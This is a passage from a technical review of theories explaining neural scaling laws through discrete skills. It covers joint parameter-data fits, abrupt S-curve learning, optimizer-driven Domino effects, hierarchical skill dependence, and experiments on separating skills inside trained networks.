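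L(N, U) = L_∞ + (A/N + B/U^(1/(α+1)))^α

The law agrees with both of the original conversions, because the excess loss falls as N^-α with unlimited data and as U^(−α/(α+1)) with an unlimited network. The paper acknowledges that those conversions do not determine a unique joint law. Adding reciprocals is convenient, but many other formulas have the same two limits.

For this reason the paper also fits a more flexible version, *SoftQ*, with one additional constant ρ that sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other:

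L(N, U) = L_∞ + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(α+1)))^(α/ρ)

At ρ = 1, this is the law above. As ρ grows very large, it becomes the original rule, in which only the scarcer resource counts. The table compares both versions with the additive formula and with a law that Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which repeated tokens and surplus parameters count for less and less. The errors are root-mean-square differences between predicted and measured loss, and the losses themselves are around 3. For the middle column, the paper fitted each law to the networks with 100 to 300 million tokens and used it to predict the losses of the other five.

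| Law | Constants to fit | Error on all 20 networks | Error on unseen 400M-token networks | Error on results of another group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Diminishing value (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Joint quanta law | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The joint quanta law has the fewest constants, yet its error is 40% to 50% lower than that of the additive formula. SoftQ reduces the error further. The results from the other group, Konwoo Kim and colleagues, are a useful check because they come from a separate set of training runs.

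The fitted value of ρ was 0.80 for the paper's own networks and 1.45 for those of Kim and colleagues. Both are far below the very large values that would reproduce the original rule, so these fits are evidence against the idea that parameters and data limit learning independently. They provide much less evidence about quanta, because any theory in which both resources limit one hidden quantity, and the excess loss falls as a power of that quantity, leads to a formula of this type. The quantity could be a count of discrete skills or something continuous.

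The constants also vary too much between fits to describe the skills in the text. In the SoftQ fit to all 20 networks, α is 0.14 and the floor L_∞ is 0.31. Leaving out the 400-million-token networks lowers the floor to almost zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict every token of web text with certainty. For the results of Kim and colleagues, α is 0.59 and the floor is 2.44. An α of 0.14 implies a long tail of rare skills, while an α of 0.59 implies that a few common skills account for most of the reduction in loss. The formula can therefore predict the loss of a network within or just beyond the range of the experiments, but it doesn't show which picture of the skills is correct.

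The joint quanta law helps explain why exponents from different studies are so hard to compare. If a researcher keeps the data fixed and trains larger and larger networks, the law predicts that, for large N, the gap between the loss and the best value that much data allows will shrink as 1/N, whatever α is. The measured exponent would then be close to 1 and would not depend on use frequencies. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports fits of this kind for networks trained with an extra method against memorisation. The exponents were between 0.50 and 0.82, several times the α of 0.14 from the joint fit. A study that measured both exponents at whatever network size and amount of data were available would get some mixture of the two, and comparing it with α_N/(α_N+1) would not test the theory.

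## Why a single skill is learned abruptly

The formulas for parameters, data and steps all treat a skill as either present or absent. But gradient descent changes a network's parameters by small amounts, which do not obviously lead to a jump. The skill-based account therefore needs a mechanism that turns many small updates into one abrupt improvement, and does so earlier for common skills than for rare ones.

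### Two layers and an S-shaped curve

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, attribute the jump to networks having layers. Their model starts with the solution to each of the sparse parity puzzles of Michaud and colleagues, and only has to learn how strongly to apply each solution. For skill k, it multiplies the solution by two adjustable numbers, a and b, which stand for two layers of a network. The skill is fully learned when a × b reaches a target value, taken here as 1.

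Because the model multiplies a by b, a small change in a matters only in proportion to b, and the reverse. If both start near zero, neither has much effect on the error, so gradient descent hardly moves them. As a grows, b starts to move faster, which in turn speeds up a. Let r be the strength of the skill, a × b. If a and b start out equal, then

dr/dt = 2η p_k × r × (1 − r)

where η is the learning rate (the size of the updates) and p_k is the use frequency. The factor r makes growth proportional to what the model has already learned, and the factor 1 − r slows it down near the end. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

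r(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_0 − 1) e^(−2η p_k t))

Suppose the starting strength r_0 is one ten-thousandth and time is measured in units of 1/(2η p_k). The loss on examples that need the skill is proportional to (1 − r)².

| Time | Strength of the skill | Loss remaining on its examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 97% |
| 7 | 10% | 81% |
| 9.2 | 50% | 25% |
| 11 | 86% | 2% |
| 14 | 99% | under 0.01% |

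The strength grows 146-fold in the first five units of time, but the loss barely falls. Most of the drop happens between times 7 and 11.

*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a one-layer model, in which a single number moves towards its target at a rate proportional to the remaining distance. Progress is therefore fastest at the start, and there is no plateau. A two-layer model can also learn without a plateau. If a starts out much larger than b, a hardly changes, the feedback between them breaks down, and b learns much as it would in a one-layer model.

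The jump looks more abrupt when the starting strength is smaller. The climb from 5% to 95% always takes 5.9 units of time, but the wait before it is 6.3 units for a starting strength of one ten-thousandth and 15.5 units for one hundred-millionth. The wait grows only logarithmically as the starting strength shrinks.

The unit of time is proportional to 1/p_k, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to start and ten times as long to climb. The learning periods of neighbouring skills on the list therefore overlap. With α = 0.4 and a starting strength of one ten-thousandth, when the 1,000th skill reaches 95%, every skill from there to about the 1,600th is between 5% and 95%. (This follows from the equation and is not in the paper.) In what Nam and colleagues call stage-like training, each skill is complete before the next one starts, but with these values only the most common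 skill meets that condition. The quantization model's number n of learned skills is thus a sharp cutoff within a wide range of partly learned skills.

### How well the solvable model matches trained networks

Summing the S-curves over many skills gives the same exponents as the quantization model: α for parameters, and α/(α+1) for both data and training time. Michaud and colleagues assumed that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, whereas here it follows from gradient descent. Nam and colleagues also derive an exponent for compute, defined as parameters times training time. The best use of compute is to train just long enough to learn the last skill the network has room for, and the loss then falls as compute to the power −α/(α+2). With Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076, this gives a compute exponent of 0.037, while they measured 0.050 in fits without a loss floor.

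Abrupt learning can explain why abilities appear suddenly, but the exponent for training time is not evidence for S-curves. The derivation assumes only that progress on each skill depends on its frequency multiplied by the training time. A one-layer model, which learns every skill gradually from the start, also meets this condition and gives the same exponent, α/(α+1).

The timing of individual skills is a better test. Real networks have to discover the solution to each puzzle, so Nam and colleagues added one correction for each resource, which they set by training a network on a single puzzle. They then used the corrected model to predict how a network with one hidden layer would learn five puzzles with α = 0.6. The corrections were:

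- Training time: the real network progressed 22 times more slowly than the uncorrected model.
- Data: it needed about 800 examples of a puzzle to learn it.
- Size: it needed about four hidden neurons per puzzle.

With these values, the model predicted fairly well when each of the five skills would appear. Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, the architecture that most language models use, on five puzzles with α = 0.9. The time each skill took to reach 5% grew as k^(α+1), as predicted.

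The model matched trained networks less closely once a skill began to appear. Trained networks took longer than the model to finish learning a puzzle, because several neurons contribute to each solution and each neuron follows its own S-curve. The results for network size varied a lot between runs, since networks sometimes used neurons for rare puzzles before they had learned common ones.

For data, the model predicts that a skill's strength after d examples is 1 − √(1 − d/800), which is 29% after 400 examples and 50% after 600. Real networks learned less than this from the first few examples and then improved more suddenly. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise among the examples of common skills. The more sudden improvement favours the threshold rule of Michaud and colleagues. But five puzzles are a small test, and in the model each example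 involves only one puzzle, so the puzzles cannot interfere with one another.

### When learning one skill delays another

In the solvable model, a network makes progress on every skill at once. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues, including Michaud and Tegmark, found a different pattern when they trained a small network on two parity puzzles, one ten times as common as the other. If learning time were proportional to 1/p_k, the rarer puzzle would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to improve quickly on it just as it finished learning the common one. They call this the *Domino effect*.

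Their explanation is based on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. *SignGD* uses only the gradient's sign and moves every parameter by the same amount. *Adam*, the standard choice for transformers, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, and its behavior falls between the two.

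If the common skill contributes a gradient of +0.9 to some parameter and the rare skill contributes −0.1, the sum is +0.8, and SignGD makes the same update it would make without the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient shrinks towards zero, and the rare skill's gradient determines the sign. The rare skill then gets full-size updates, however rare it is.

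Liu and colleagues built three models of this process, each simpler than the one before:

- **Geometry model:** Each skill is a direction in the space of all the network's parameters, and its level is the distance that the parameters have moved in that direction. An ordinary optimizer then reduces the loss. With two perpendicular skills, the learning time of the rarer one grew as 1/p under plain gradient descent. Under SignGD it levelled off at twice that of the common skill. Adam fell in between.
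- **Resource model:** The optimizer has a fixed budget of movement, and each skill gets a share in proportion to its current gradient. If u_k is the part of skill k that the network has not yet learned, then u_k falls at a rate proportional to p_k u_k / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + W). W stands for movement wasted on noise.
- **Domino model:** There is no waste, and every skill is far more common than the next. The network learns the skills strictly one at a time, and each takes the same time.

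Michaud and colleagues trained the networks in their toy experiment with Adam, so these models help to explain why learning time there grew more slowly than 1/p_k.

The Domino model also changes the scaling exponents. If n skills take n times as long as one, the number of learned skills is proportional to the number of steps S, and the excess loss falls as S^-α. Therefore

α_S = α = α_N

whereas the quantization model says that α_S should always be smaller than α_N. (Liu and colleagues write the frequencies as k^-α, so their α is larger by 1 than the one used here, and their formula reads α − 1.)

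Liu and colleagues argue that published exponents seem more in line with the Domino model than with the quantization model. Given Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.34, the Domino model predicts the same exponent for steps or data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.28, which is closer to the quantization model's 0.25, but a later reanalysis of the same experiments, which Liu and colleagues cite, found 0.37. Because these two fits to the same data favour different models, they cannot settle which model is better. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the Domino model fully describes scaling.

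Their experiments with multitask sparse parity did not settle the question either. They tried four settings of Adam, and none gave exactly the Domino exponents. With the best-performing settings, both α_S and α_N tended to lie between α/(α+1) and α. That is a problem for both models, which predict that α_N equals α.

The Domino model's assumption that each skill is far more common than the next also fits a power law poorly. In the Resource model, u_k^(1/p_k) is the same for every skill at any moment, where u_k is the fraction of skill k left to learn and p_k is its frequency. When the network has 1% of a common skill left to learn, it has 95% left of a skill that is 100 times rarer, and 60% left of one that is nine times rarer. But under a power law, the 1,000th and 1,001st most common skills have almost the same frequency, so the network learns them almost together. Liu and colleagues saw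 a clear Domino effect only for steep distributions and the first few skills.

The equality α_S = α can hold even if skills are not learned strictly one at a time, as long as the waste is small. In Liu and colleagues' solution, the total training time is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the number of skills learned. The second, the waste, is W times a quantity that grows as 1/p_n, where n is the rarest skill learned so far. If skill frequencies follow a power law, the waste grows as n^(α+1) and eventually exceeds the first term, so α_S returns to α/(α+1). Smaller learning rates and larger batches reduce W and so delay this change. On this reading, the Domino and quantization formulas describe earlier and later stages of the same process.

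The Geometry model can also represent a network with more skills to learn than parameters. The directions of the skills then overlap, so progress on one can help or harm another, and some skills end up worse than chance. With 1,000 skills and α = 0, Liu and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of about 0.34, where simple counting gives 0. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same value for language models, but this may well be a coincidence, because it is one match at one value of α in a system with at most about a thousand parameters. The overlap matters more for the theory, because a skill that improves and then gets worse does not fit the assumption that a network either has a skill or lacks it.

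None of these three models produces an S-curve for a single skill. In the Geometry model, a skill trained alone with plain gradient descent improves fastest at the start, and in the Domino model it improves at a constant speed. The three models explain the order and timing of skills, but explaining the plateau still requires the feedback between layers.

### A proof for shallow networks

Nam and colleagues built the skills into their model in advance, and Liu and colleagues assigned each skill a direction. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is abrupt in a network that has to find the skills itself.

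In this setting, each input is a list of d random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The correct output is a sum of P terms, each representing one skill. Each term projects the input onto one hidden direction, applies a fixed function, and multiplies the result by a weight a_p. The network has one hidden layer and starts with tiny random parameters. Plain gradient descent trains both layers at once on the squared error, using one new example per step.

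At the start, every neuron is almost perpendicular to every hidden direction, with a squared overlap of about 1/d. For one of the simplest functions that the theorem allows, the squared overlap q between a neuron and its direction grows approximately as

dq/dt = 8 a_p q²

so that q(t) = 1/(1/q_0 − 8 a_p t) while q is small. Growth in proportion to q² makes for a sharper jump than the growth in proportion to r in the solvable model. If q starts at 0.001, it is only 0.002 halfway to the critical time, 0.01 at 90% of the way, and 0.1 at 99%. In the solvable model with a starting strength of one ten-thousandth, the skill is already 28% complete after 90% of the time that it takes to reach 50%.

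The theorem gives each hidden direction a critical time proportional to 1/a_p. Just before that time, the squared overlap is still at most 1/√d, and just after it, the overlap is nearly complete. As d grows, the length of this transition shrinks toward zero as a fraction of the waiting time.

The difficult part of the proof is handling interference, since several directions can attract the same neuron and several neurons can move toward the same direction. Ren and colleagues show that neurons hardly affect one another while they are tiny. Once a neuron has matched a direction, the corresponding term disappears from the error and stops attracting other neurons. The network therefore learns the terms almost independently, whereas Nam and colleagues had to build this independence into their model.

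The result holds under restrictive conditions. The hidden directions must be mutually perpendicular, and their number can be at most a small power of d. The fixed function must also be symmetric and have an *information exponent* above 2, which roughly means that the gradient initially carries very little information about the hidden direction. Ren and colleagues chose this condition because it makes each skill hard to find and so guarantees a long plateau. The theorem therefore shows that abrupt steps can add up to a smooth power law under ordinary training, but not that the skills behind language are abrupt.

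To get a scaling law, Ren and colleagues let the weights fall as a_p ∝ p^-β. Learning the p-th term then removes an amount of error proportional to p^-2β, which corresponds to α = 2β − 1 here. The exponent for the number of neurons is α, as in the quantization model, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent for steps is 2α/(α+1), twice the quantization model's value, because the terms differ in size and not in frequency. Every example involves every term, and a term that accounts for a quarter as much error takes only twice as long to learn.

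That exponent holds when the learning rate stays the same. Rarer or smaller skills require a lower learning rate, so a longer run has to lower it to learn more of them. With the best learning rate for each amount of data, the exponent falls to α/(α+1), which is the quantization model's formula.

| Account | Time to learn the k-th skill grows as | α_S | α_S if α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model, and Nam and colleagues | k^(α+1) | α/(α+1) | 0.25 |
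| Domino model | k | α | 0.34 |
| Ren and colleagues, one learning rate for all amounts of data | k^((α+1)/2) | 2α/(α+1) | 0.51 |
| Ren and colleagues, best learning rate for each amount of data | k^(α+1) | α/(α+1) | 0.25 |

The same list of skills can give an exponent anywhere from 0.25 to 0.51, so a measured α_S depends on the optimizer and the learning rate as well as on the skills. The last row is the closest match to published scaling studies, because engineers usually tune the learning rate separately for each run. But they also use Adam, which Ren and colleagues did not analyse.

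### Progress that the loss curve hides

In all the accounts with a plateau, something inside the network grows while the loss stays flat. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had already looked for such growth in networks learning a single parity puzzle. Most showed a long plateau and then a sudden drop in error. One explanation would be that gradient descent wanders at random until it finds the right bits.

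The evidence was against the idea that training finds a skill by random search. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but none of a million runs did. When Barak and colleagues started training from the same initial parameters and varied only the examples, the jump came at about the same time in each run, whereas different initial parameters led to quite different times. If the search depended on luck, the timing would have varied even between runs with the same initial parameters.

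They also found that the network makes progress before its accuracy improves. In a simplified case, they proved that the gradient at the first step is already slightly larger for the bits that matter than for the rest. The difference is too small to affect the network's answers, but repeated updates amplify it. They tracked this in practice by measuring the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which grew steadily while the loss and accuracy were flat. For an idealized network, they also proved that the error stays at 49% or more, close to random guessing, for nearly all the time the network needs to reach perfect accuracy.

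In two of the networks, which had 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons and a polynomial in place of the usual activation function, the error began to fall straight away, without a plateau. So whether learning a skill looks abrupt can depend on the network's design as well as on the skill.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, asked whether networks build recognisable parts of an algorithm during the plateau. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and several graph problems, and chose the best model size and training settings for each compute budget. In six of the tasks, the loss stayed flat or fell slowly over a wide range of budgets and then dropped steeply. The task of finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum showed this pattern with longer sequences but not with sequences of 8 numbers.

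Naidu and colleagues then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a specific quantity from a network's internal activity. For addition, one of these quantities was the carry. For breadth-first search, which visits the points of a graph in order of distance from a starting point, one was the queue of points still to visit. They used probes on networks with random weights as a baseline. The probes could read several such quantities, which they call *quiet features*, while the loss was still flat.

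A probe can find information that a network never uses. One test for this was to alter the network's internal activity just enough to make the probe undecided between its two answers, then compare the damage with the damage from removing a random direction.

| Task and feature | Loss, intact | Loss, feature removed | Loss, random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | under 10⁻⁹ | 0.031 | under 10⁻⁹ |
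| 16-bit addition, next bit of the first number | under 10⁻⁹ | under 10⁻⁹ | under 10⁻⁹ |
| 32-bit addition, next bit of the first number | under 10⁻⁹ | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, queue | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.005 |

Removing a feature usually did far more damage than removing a random direction, though removing the feature for the next bit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition or multiplication. These tests are weaker evidence about the plateau itself, because the intact addition networks had almost no loss left and so had already passed the jump. The tests show that a finished network relies on the feature, but not that an early version of the feature led to the jump. Naidu and colleagues also found that probes could no longer read many of the quiet features at the largest compute budgets. They suggest that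 the networks may have replaced these features with other representations, but did not investigate this.

"Learned or not learned" therefore describes a network's output better than its internal state. For parity, the weights move steadily towards the solution, but the loss falls only at the end. For addition, the network can represent some of the carries before its answers improve much. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as an indivisible module, but a skill can have parts and still lower the loss in one step.

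The scaling formulas still hold, because they use only each skill's contribution to the loss. The loss is less useful for finding out what a particular network contains, because two networks can have the same loss on a skill even though one has just begun the plateau and the other is a few updates from the drop.

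## Skills that depend on other skills

In the quantization model, skills are independent, so learning one does not make any other easier to learn. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) call this independence one of the model's main limitations, because people learn many skills by building on simpler ones. Similarly, a network can hardly do column addition without some way of adding single digits.

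A skill is needed more often when other skills depend on it. Suppose one prediction in 1,000 needs single-digit addition alone and five in 1,000 need column addition, which depends on single-digit addition. Single-digit addition is then needed for six predictions in 1,000, so it is more common than column addition, even though few predictions need it alone.

In polygenic predictions, which draw on several skills, how much a skill reduces the loss also depends on which skills the network already has. Suppose a task's answer is "no" only when two independent hidden conditions both hold, and each holds half the time. A network that can detect neither condition does best by giving "yes" a probability of three quarters, for an average loss of 0.56. If it can detect one, it can be certain of the answer half the time and has to guess otherwise, so its loss is 0.35. If it can detect both, its loss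 is 0. The first skill learned therefore reduces the loss by 0.21 and the second by 0.35, whichever condition the network learns to detect first. If the answer were the parity of the two conditions, the first skill would not reduce the loss at all and the second would reduce it by 0.69.

Nam and colleagues speculate that independence is still a fair approximation because training happens in stages, with the network in effect learning one skill at a time. This would reduce interference between skills that compete for the same parameters, but it gives little reason to treat skills built from other skills as independent.

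### Demand and conditional complexity

Jacopo Minniti, Aravinth Kulanthaivelu and Richard Sproat of Sakana AI added dependence between skills to the theory in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (September 2026). They kept the all-or-nothing quantum but changed the rule for which quantum a network learns next.

The *demand* for a quantum is its use frequency, p. Only the examples that need the quantum push the parameters towards it. If each of them pushes with average strength s, a step moves the parameters by about η × p × s in the direction that builds the quantum, where η is the learning rate. If the parameters have to move a distance d before the quantum works reliably, the number of steps is about

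T ≈ d / (η p s)

The ratio κ = d/s is the *conditional complexity*. It is large when the solution is far away or when the gradient points towards it only weakly. It is conditional because both d and s depend on what the network has already learned. The learning priority of a quantum is then

priority = demand / conditional complexity = p/κ

The original model's assumption that learning time is proportional to 1/p is the special case in which κ is the same for every quantum.

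One example is a network that has to compute x⁸. Learning this from scratch is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to do so three times. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 15% of examples need skill A, which has a complexity of 1, and 10% need skill B, which has a complexity of 8 without A and 1 with it. A has a priority of 0.15 and B only 0.0125, so the network learns A first, in about 7 units of time. B's priority then rises to 0.1, and the network learns it in another 10 units. Learning B directly would have taken 80.

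A network may be unable to learn some quanta until it has learned others. These prerequisites form a *partial order*, in which some pairs of quanta must be learned in sequence and others can be learned in either order. For example, a network must learn single-digit addition before column addition, but it can learn the capital of France before or after either one. The theory predicts that the network will next learn the highest-priority quantum whose prerequisites it already has.

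The weak point is κ, which depends on a direction in parameter space that nobody knows before the network has learned the quantum. If researchers can choose the complexities afterwards, the rule will fit any order of learning. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, and assumes that examples which do not need a quantum have no net effect on it. In practice, researchers mostly train networks with Adam, which shortened the wait for rare skills in the Domino experiments.

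### Parts first, or the whole at once

Minniti and colleagues tested the theory on *hierarchical sparse parity*, a task that arranges small puzzles in trees. Each puzzle has its own hidden pair of bits. At the top of a tree, the answer is the parity of that pair. Lower down, the answer depends on the parity of the puzzle's own pair and the answer to the puzzle above it. It is 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise (an operation called NAND). The network receives the bits, a label for the puzzle and the correct answer, but has to discover the pairs and the tree. If parity were used instead of NAND, each chain would reduce to one long parity, and the order of the puzzles would make no difference.

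They first left out the trees, to see how far frequency alone determines the order of learning. They trained a network on 64 two-bit puzzles that appeared with different frequencies. The headline rank correlation between a puzzle's frequency and the time at which the network learned it was −0.80, where −1 would mean that the network learned the puzzles exactly in order from most to least frequent. Four reruns, with new starting parameters or a new assignment of frequencies to puzzles, gave weaker correlations, between −0.63 and −0.77. Some of the scatter probably comes from puzzles that share bits.

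In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks was the NAND of one private bit and a three-bit parity shared by eight tasks. In the task that Minniti and colleagues examined closely, the network learned the private bit by step 750. The loss then stayed close to 0.35, the value calculated above for knowing one of two conditions, until the network learned the shared part more than 10,000 steps later. The shared part had the higher demand, because seven other tasks also needed it, but a three-bit parity is much harder to find than a single bit. This fits the theory, but it is one task in one run, and a network that does not compute the two parts separately could produce the same loss levels.

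With two-level trees, the mix of training data decided whether the network learned the upper puzzle before the lower one that was built on it. Minniti and colleagues compared 96 such pairs, pooled over three runs:

| How often the lower puzzle appeared, relative to the upper one | Pairs in which the network learned the lower puzzle first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

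The answer to a lower puzzle depends on at most four bits, and a network that sees the puzzle often enough can apparently learn it whole. Minniti and colleagues describe this as a flatter partial order over the same target functions. That description is reasonable, but it means that a task's designer cannot infer the network's skills from how the task was built and has to watch the network train.

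Learning a composite skill directly, without first learning its parts, is much harder when the skill is complicated. In the narrow-AI study, Michaud and colleagues used a task called *compositional multitask sparse parity*. As in the original toy task, control bits select puzzles with hidden sets of task bits, but several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the selected sets together. They used four puzzles with four hidden bits each, among 64 task bits, so solving all four together meant computing the parity of 16 bits.

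Of 40 networks trained on equal amounts of the four single puzzles and the combination, 27 learned the combination within two billion examples, usually within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the combination, and none learned it within two billion examples, although the combination made up only a fifth of the first group's training.

The number of possible choices makes this less surprising. There are about 635,000 ways to choose the 4 bits of a single puzzle from 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose the 16 bits of the combination. A network that has already solved the four single puzzles only needs to compute the parity of their four answers. In the Sakana framework's terms, narrow training raised the demand for the combination from 20% to 100%, but without the single puzzles its complexity stayed far too high for the network to learn it.

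Networks with two hidden layers learned the combination much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably (27 of 40 against 19). This suggests that the second layer uses answers computed in the first. However, broad training also helped networks with one hidden layer, which have no second layer to combine the answers, so this kind of reuse cannot be the whole explanation.

Michaud and colleagues describe the task as fairly contrived, and note that developers do not have to train self-driving cars on a broad collection of text. The experiment shows that a narrow skill can require broad training. How often this happens with real skills is an open question. It matters for the theory because, if it happens often, a skill's frequency in the training data would be a poor guide to when a network learns it.

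### Power laws from the shape of the hierarchy

Minniti and colleagues also try to derive the power law in use frequencies from the partial order. Skills near the root, such as recognising a noun phrase, serve many purposes. Skills further down, such as debugging an off-by-one error in a loop, are more numerous, and each is needed less often. Suppose that the number of skills grows by a factor g at each level, and that the demand for a typical skill falls by a factor h. A skill at depth d then has a rank k of about g^d and a demand proportional to h^-d. Eliminating d gives

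p_k ∝ k^-(log h / log g)

so α + 1 = log h / log g. If the number of skills doubles at each level while the demand for each falls by a factor of 2.3, α is 0.2. For α to be positive, h has to be larger than g, which means that each level as a whole serves fewer predictions than the one above it.

This shows how a power law can arise from two quantities that both change exponentially with depth. But it replaces one assumption with another, that the two rates keep the same ratio over the whole range of depths, and Minniti and colleagues don't report measurements of either rate in natural language. To get from frequencies to a loss curve, they also assume that each missed quantum adds about the same amount to the loss.

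They tested the resulting exponents on hierarchical sparse parity, where they set the demands themselves. To test the parameter exponent, they trained networks of ten widths on 504 puzzles. To test the data exponent, they trained one very wide network per value of α on 4,088 puzzles, using fresh examples at every step, so this exponent corresponds to α_S in this report's notation.

| α set by design | Fitted α_N | Predicted α_S | Fitted α_S | α_S, first half of the fitted range | α_S, second half |
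|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The exponents for parameters differ from the prediction by 1.4% to 5.7%, and those for training examples by 9.9% to 26.7%. The percentages for training examples understate the problem, because each fitted exponent is an average over a curve that keeps bending. The fit covers only the middle of each curve, between an early and a late plateau, and the slope in the first half of that range is up to 3.7 times the slope in the second. The parameter fits are steadier, but some networks suddenly lost skills late in training, and the researchers chose which checkpoints to use for one of the three curves after seeing this.

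Half of all examples also fell on the deepest level when α was 0.2, which increases the benefit of learning those puzzles directly. So the network may not have used the hierarchy that the prediction is based on, and good agreement between exponents would not show whether it did.

A hierarchy can also produce a power law because deeper levels take more data to discover. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, generated artificial data from a random grammar. The generator replaces a label with a short sequence of symbols, then replaces each of those with another sequence, and so on for L levels until it reaches the tokens. Each level has v symbols, and each symbol has m possible replacement rules. The rules at one level have power-law frequencies, p_k ∝ k^-(α+1), and the rules at the other levels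 are equally common. Their central assumption is that a network learns a rule once there is enough training data to distinguish the rule's effect on correlations between symbols from chance.

When the task is to recover the original label, the error eventually falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), the same exponent that Hutter and the quantization model give for data. But the power law begins only after about v × m^(L−1) examples. With 25 symbols and 25 rules, that is 625 examples for two levels and about 390,000 for four. Convolutional networks, a type often used for images, followed these predictions closely.

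When the network instead predicts the next token and all rules are equally common, it learns the hierarchy around the last token one level at a time, and each further level takes about m² times as many examples. If each level also removes the same fraction of the remaining loss, the steps in the loss follow a power law. For example, with m = 10 rules per symbol and a loss that halves at each level, the loss would halve each time the data grew a hundredfold, which gives an exponent of 0.15. Giving the rules power-law frequencies changed the details of the curve but not its exponent.

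Cagnetta and colleagues therefore propose the hierarchical structure of language as a prime candidate for explaining how language models scale. If they are right, a measured exponent for data would contain no information about α, so it couldn't be used to estimate how long the tail of rare skills is. But their grammar is much more regular than any language. Every symbol has the same number of rules, every rule produces a sequence of the same length, and no two symbols can produce the same sequence.

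### Finding the parts inside a network

Minniti and colleagues also looked for dependent skills in a network whose skills they had not designed. They trained a small transformer on 300 numbers of up to six digits to write each in words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". For each word the network had to predict, they measured how much the training updates at each stage improved the prediction. They then searched for groups of predictions that improved over the same period, and kept 13 as candidate quanta. They used these to build a *Q-model*, a sparser network in which each candidate is either on or off for a given prediction and can pass a signal to later candidates. They fitted this model to the transformer at 200 points in its training.

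The Q-model has 35.7% of the transformer's parameters (10,432 against 29,196). When both are given the correct words so far, it chooses the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. They match less closely when they have to write whole numbers. The transformer got 70.3% of a held-out set exactly right, and the Q-model got 45.7%.

The all-or-nothing candidates accounted for 45% to 53% of the variation in the measured progress, depending on the layer. A conventional decomposition with the same number of components, but without that restriction, accounted for 75% to 79%. Much of the network's learning therefore did not consist of improvements that each prediction either shares or doesn't.

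Other findings were more favourable to the theory. Most of the Q-model's smallest units matched a simple description, such as being active after the word "hundred", and candidates needed for fewer predictions tended to appear later. Minniti and colleagues compared the order of appearance with demand divided by complexity, using the number of groups of neurons involved in the relevant updates as a rough substitute for complexity. The correlation was about −0.75, which has the predicted sign, but all the evidence came from one training run.

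The Q-model had no clean unit for skipping zeros, as in 3,002, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues wrote a 20-step program for the task, trained a Q-model on its structure, and used that model's internal signals as an additional training target for a larger transformer. The share of numbers the transformer got exactly right rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, and from 61.7% to 89.0% for numbers with zeros in the middle. So a network of that size could learn the general procedure, but it had not done so from 300 examples with ordinary training.

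They acknowledge that they have not tried the framework on natural language or on a large language model. They don't know whether the same units would appear in another run, or whether changing a unit in the Q-model has the same effect as changing the corresponding mechanism in the transformer. They note that a network may acquire a parity in one coordinated change, while a complex skill could develop gradually from many half-learned routines.

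Skills that are distinct in a network's behaviour need not occupy separate parts of the network. In the narrow-AI study, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then tried to keep one family and delete the other. They removed neurons starting with those that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. Performance on that family fell quickly. A short period of retraining restored it, but could often also restore some performance on the unwanted family. The two families were much more entangled for some random starting parameters than for others.

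But when they first trained the network further on the wanted family, with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together, they could remove more neurons, and the unwanted family did not come back. So the skills were separable, but nothing in ordinary training had pushed the network to separate them.

They also cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise it in Python code. Removing the neurons that seemed least relevant to Python worked no better than removing random neurons, once the remaining network was moderately retrained. Their method was simple, and a better one might find a set of Python neurons. But if skills generally share neurons, the original model's conversion from parameters to skills is doubtful, because it gives each quantum its own fixed number of parameters.

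Michaud and colleagues connect this to the question of where current models get their generality. If it comes from many diverse circuits for particular tasks, developers should in principle be able to move the relevant circuits into a small specialised model. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, making a narrow system as strong as a general one may be hard. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

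### Competence at combinations

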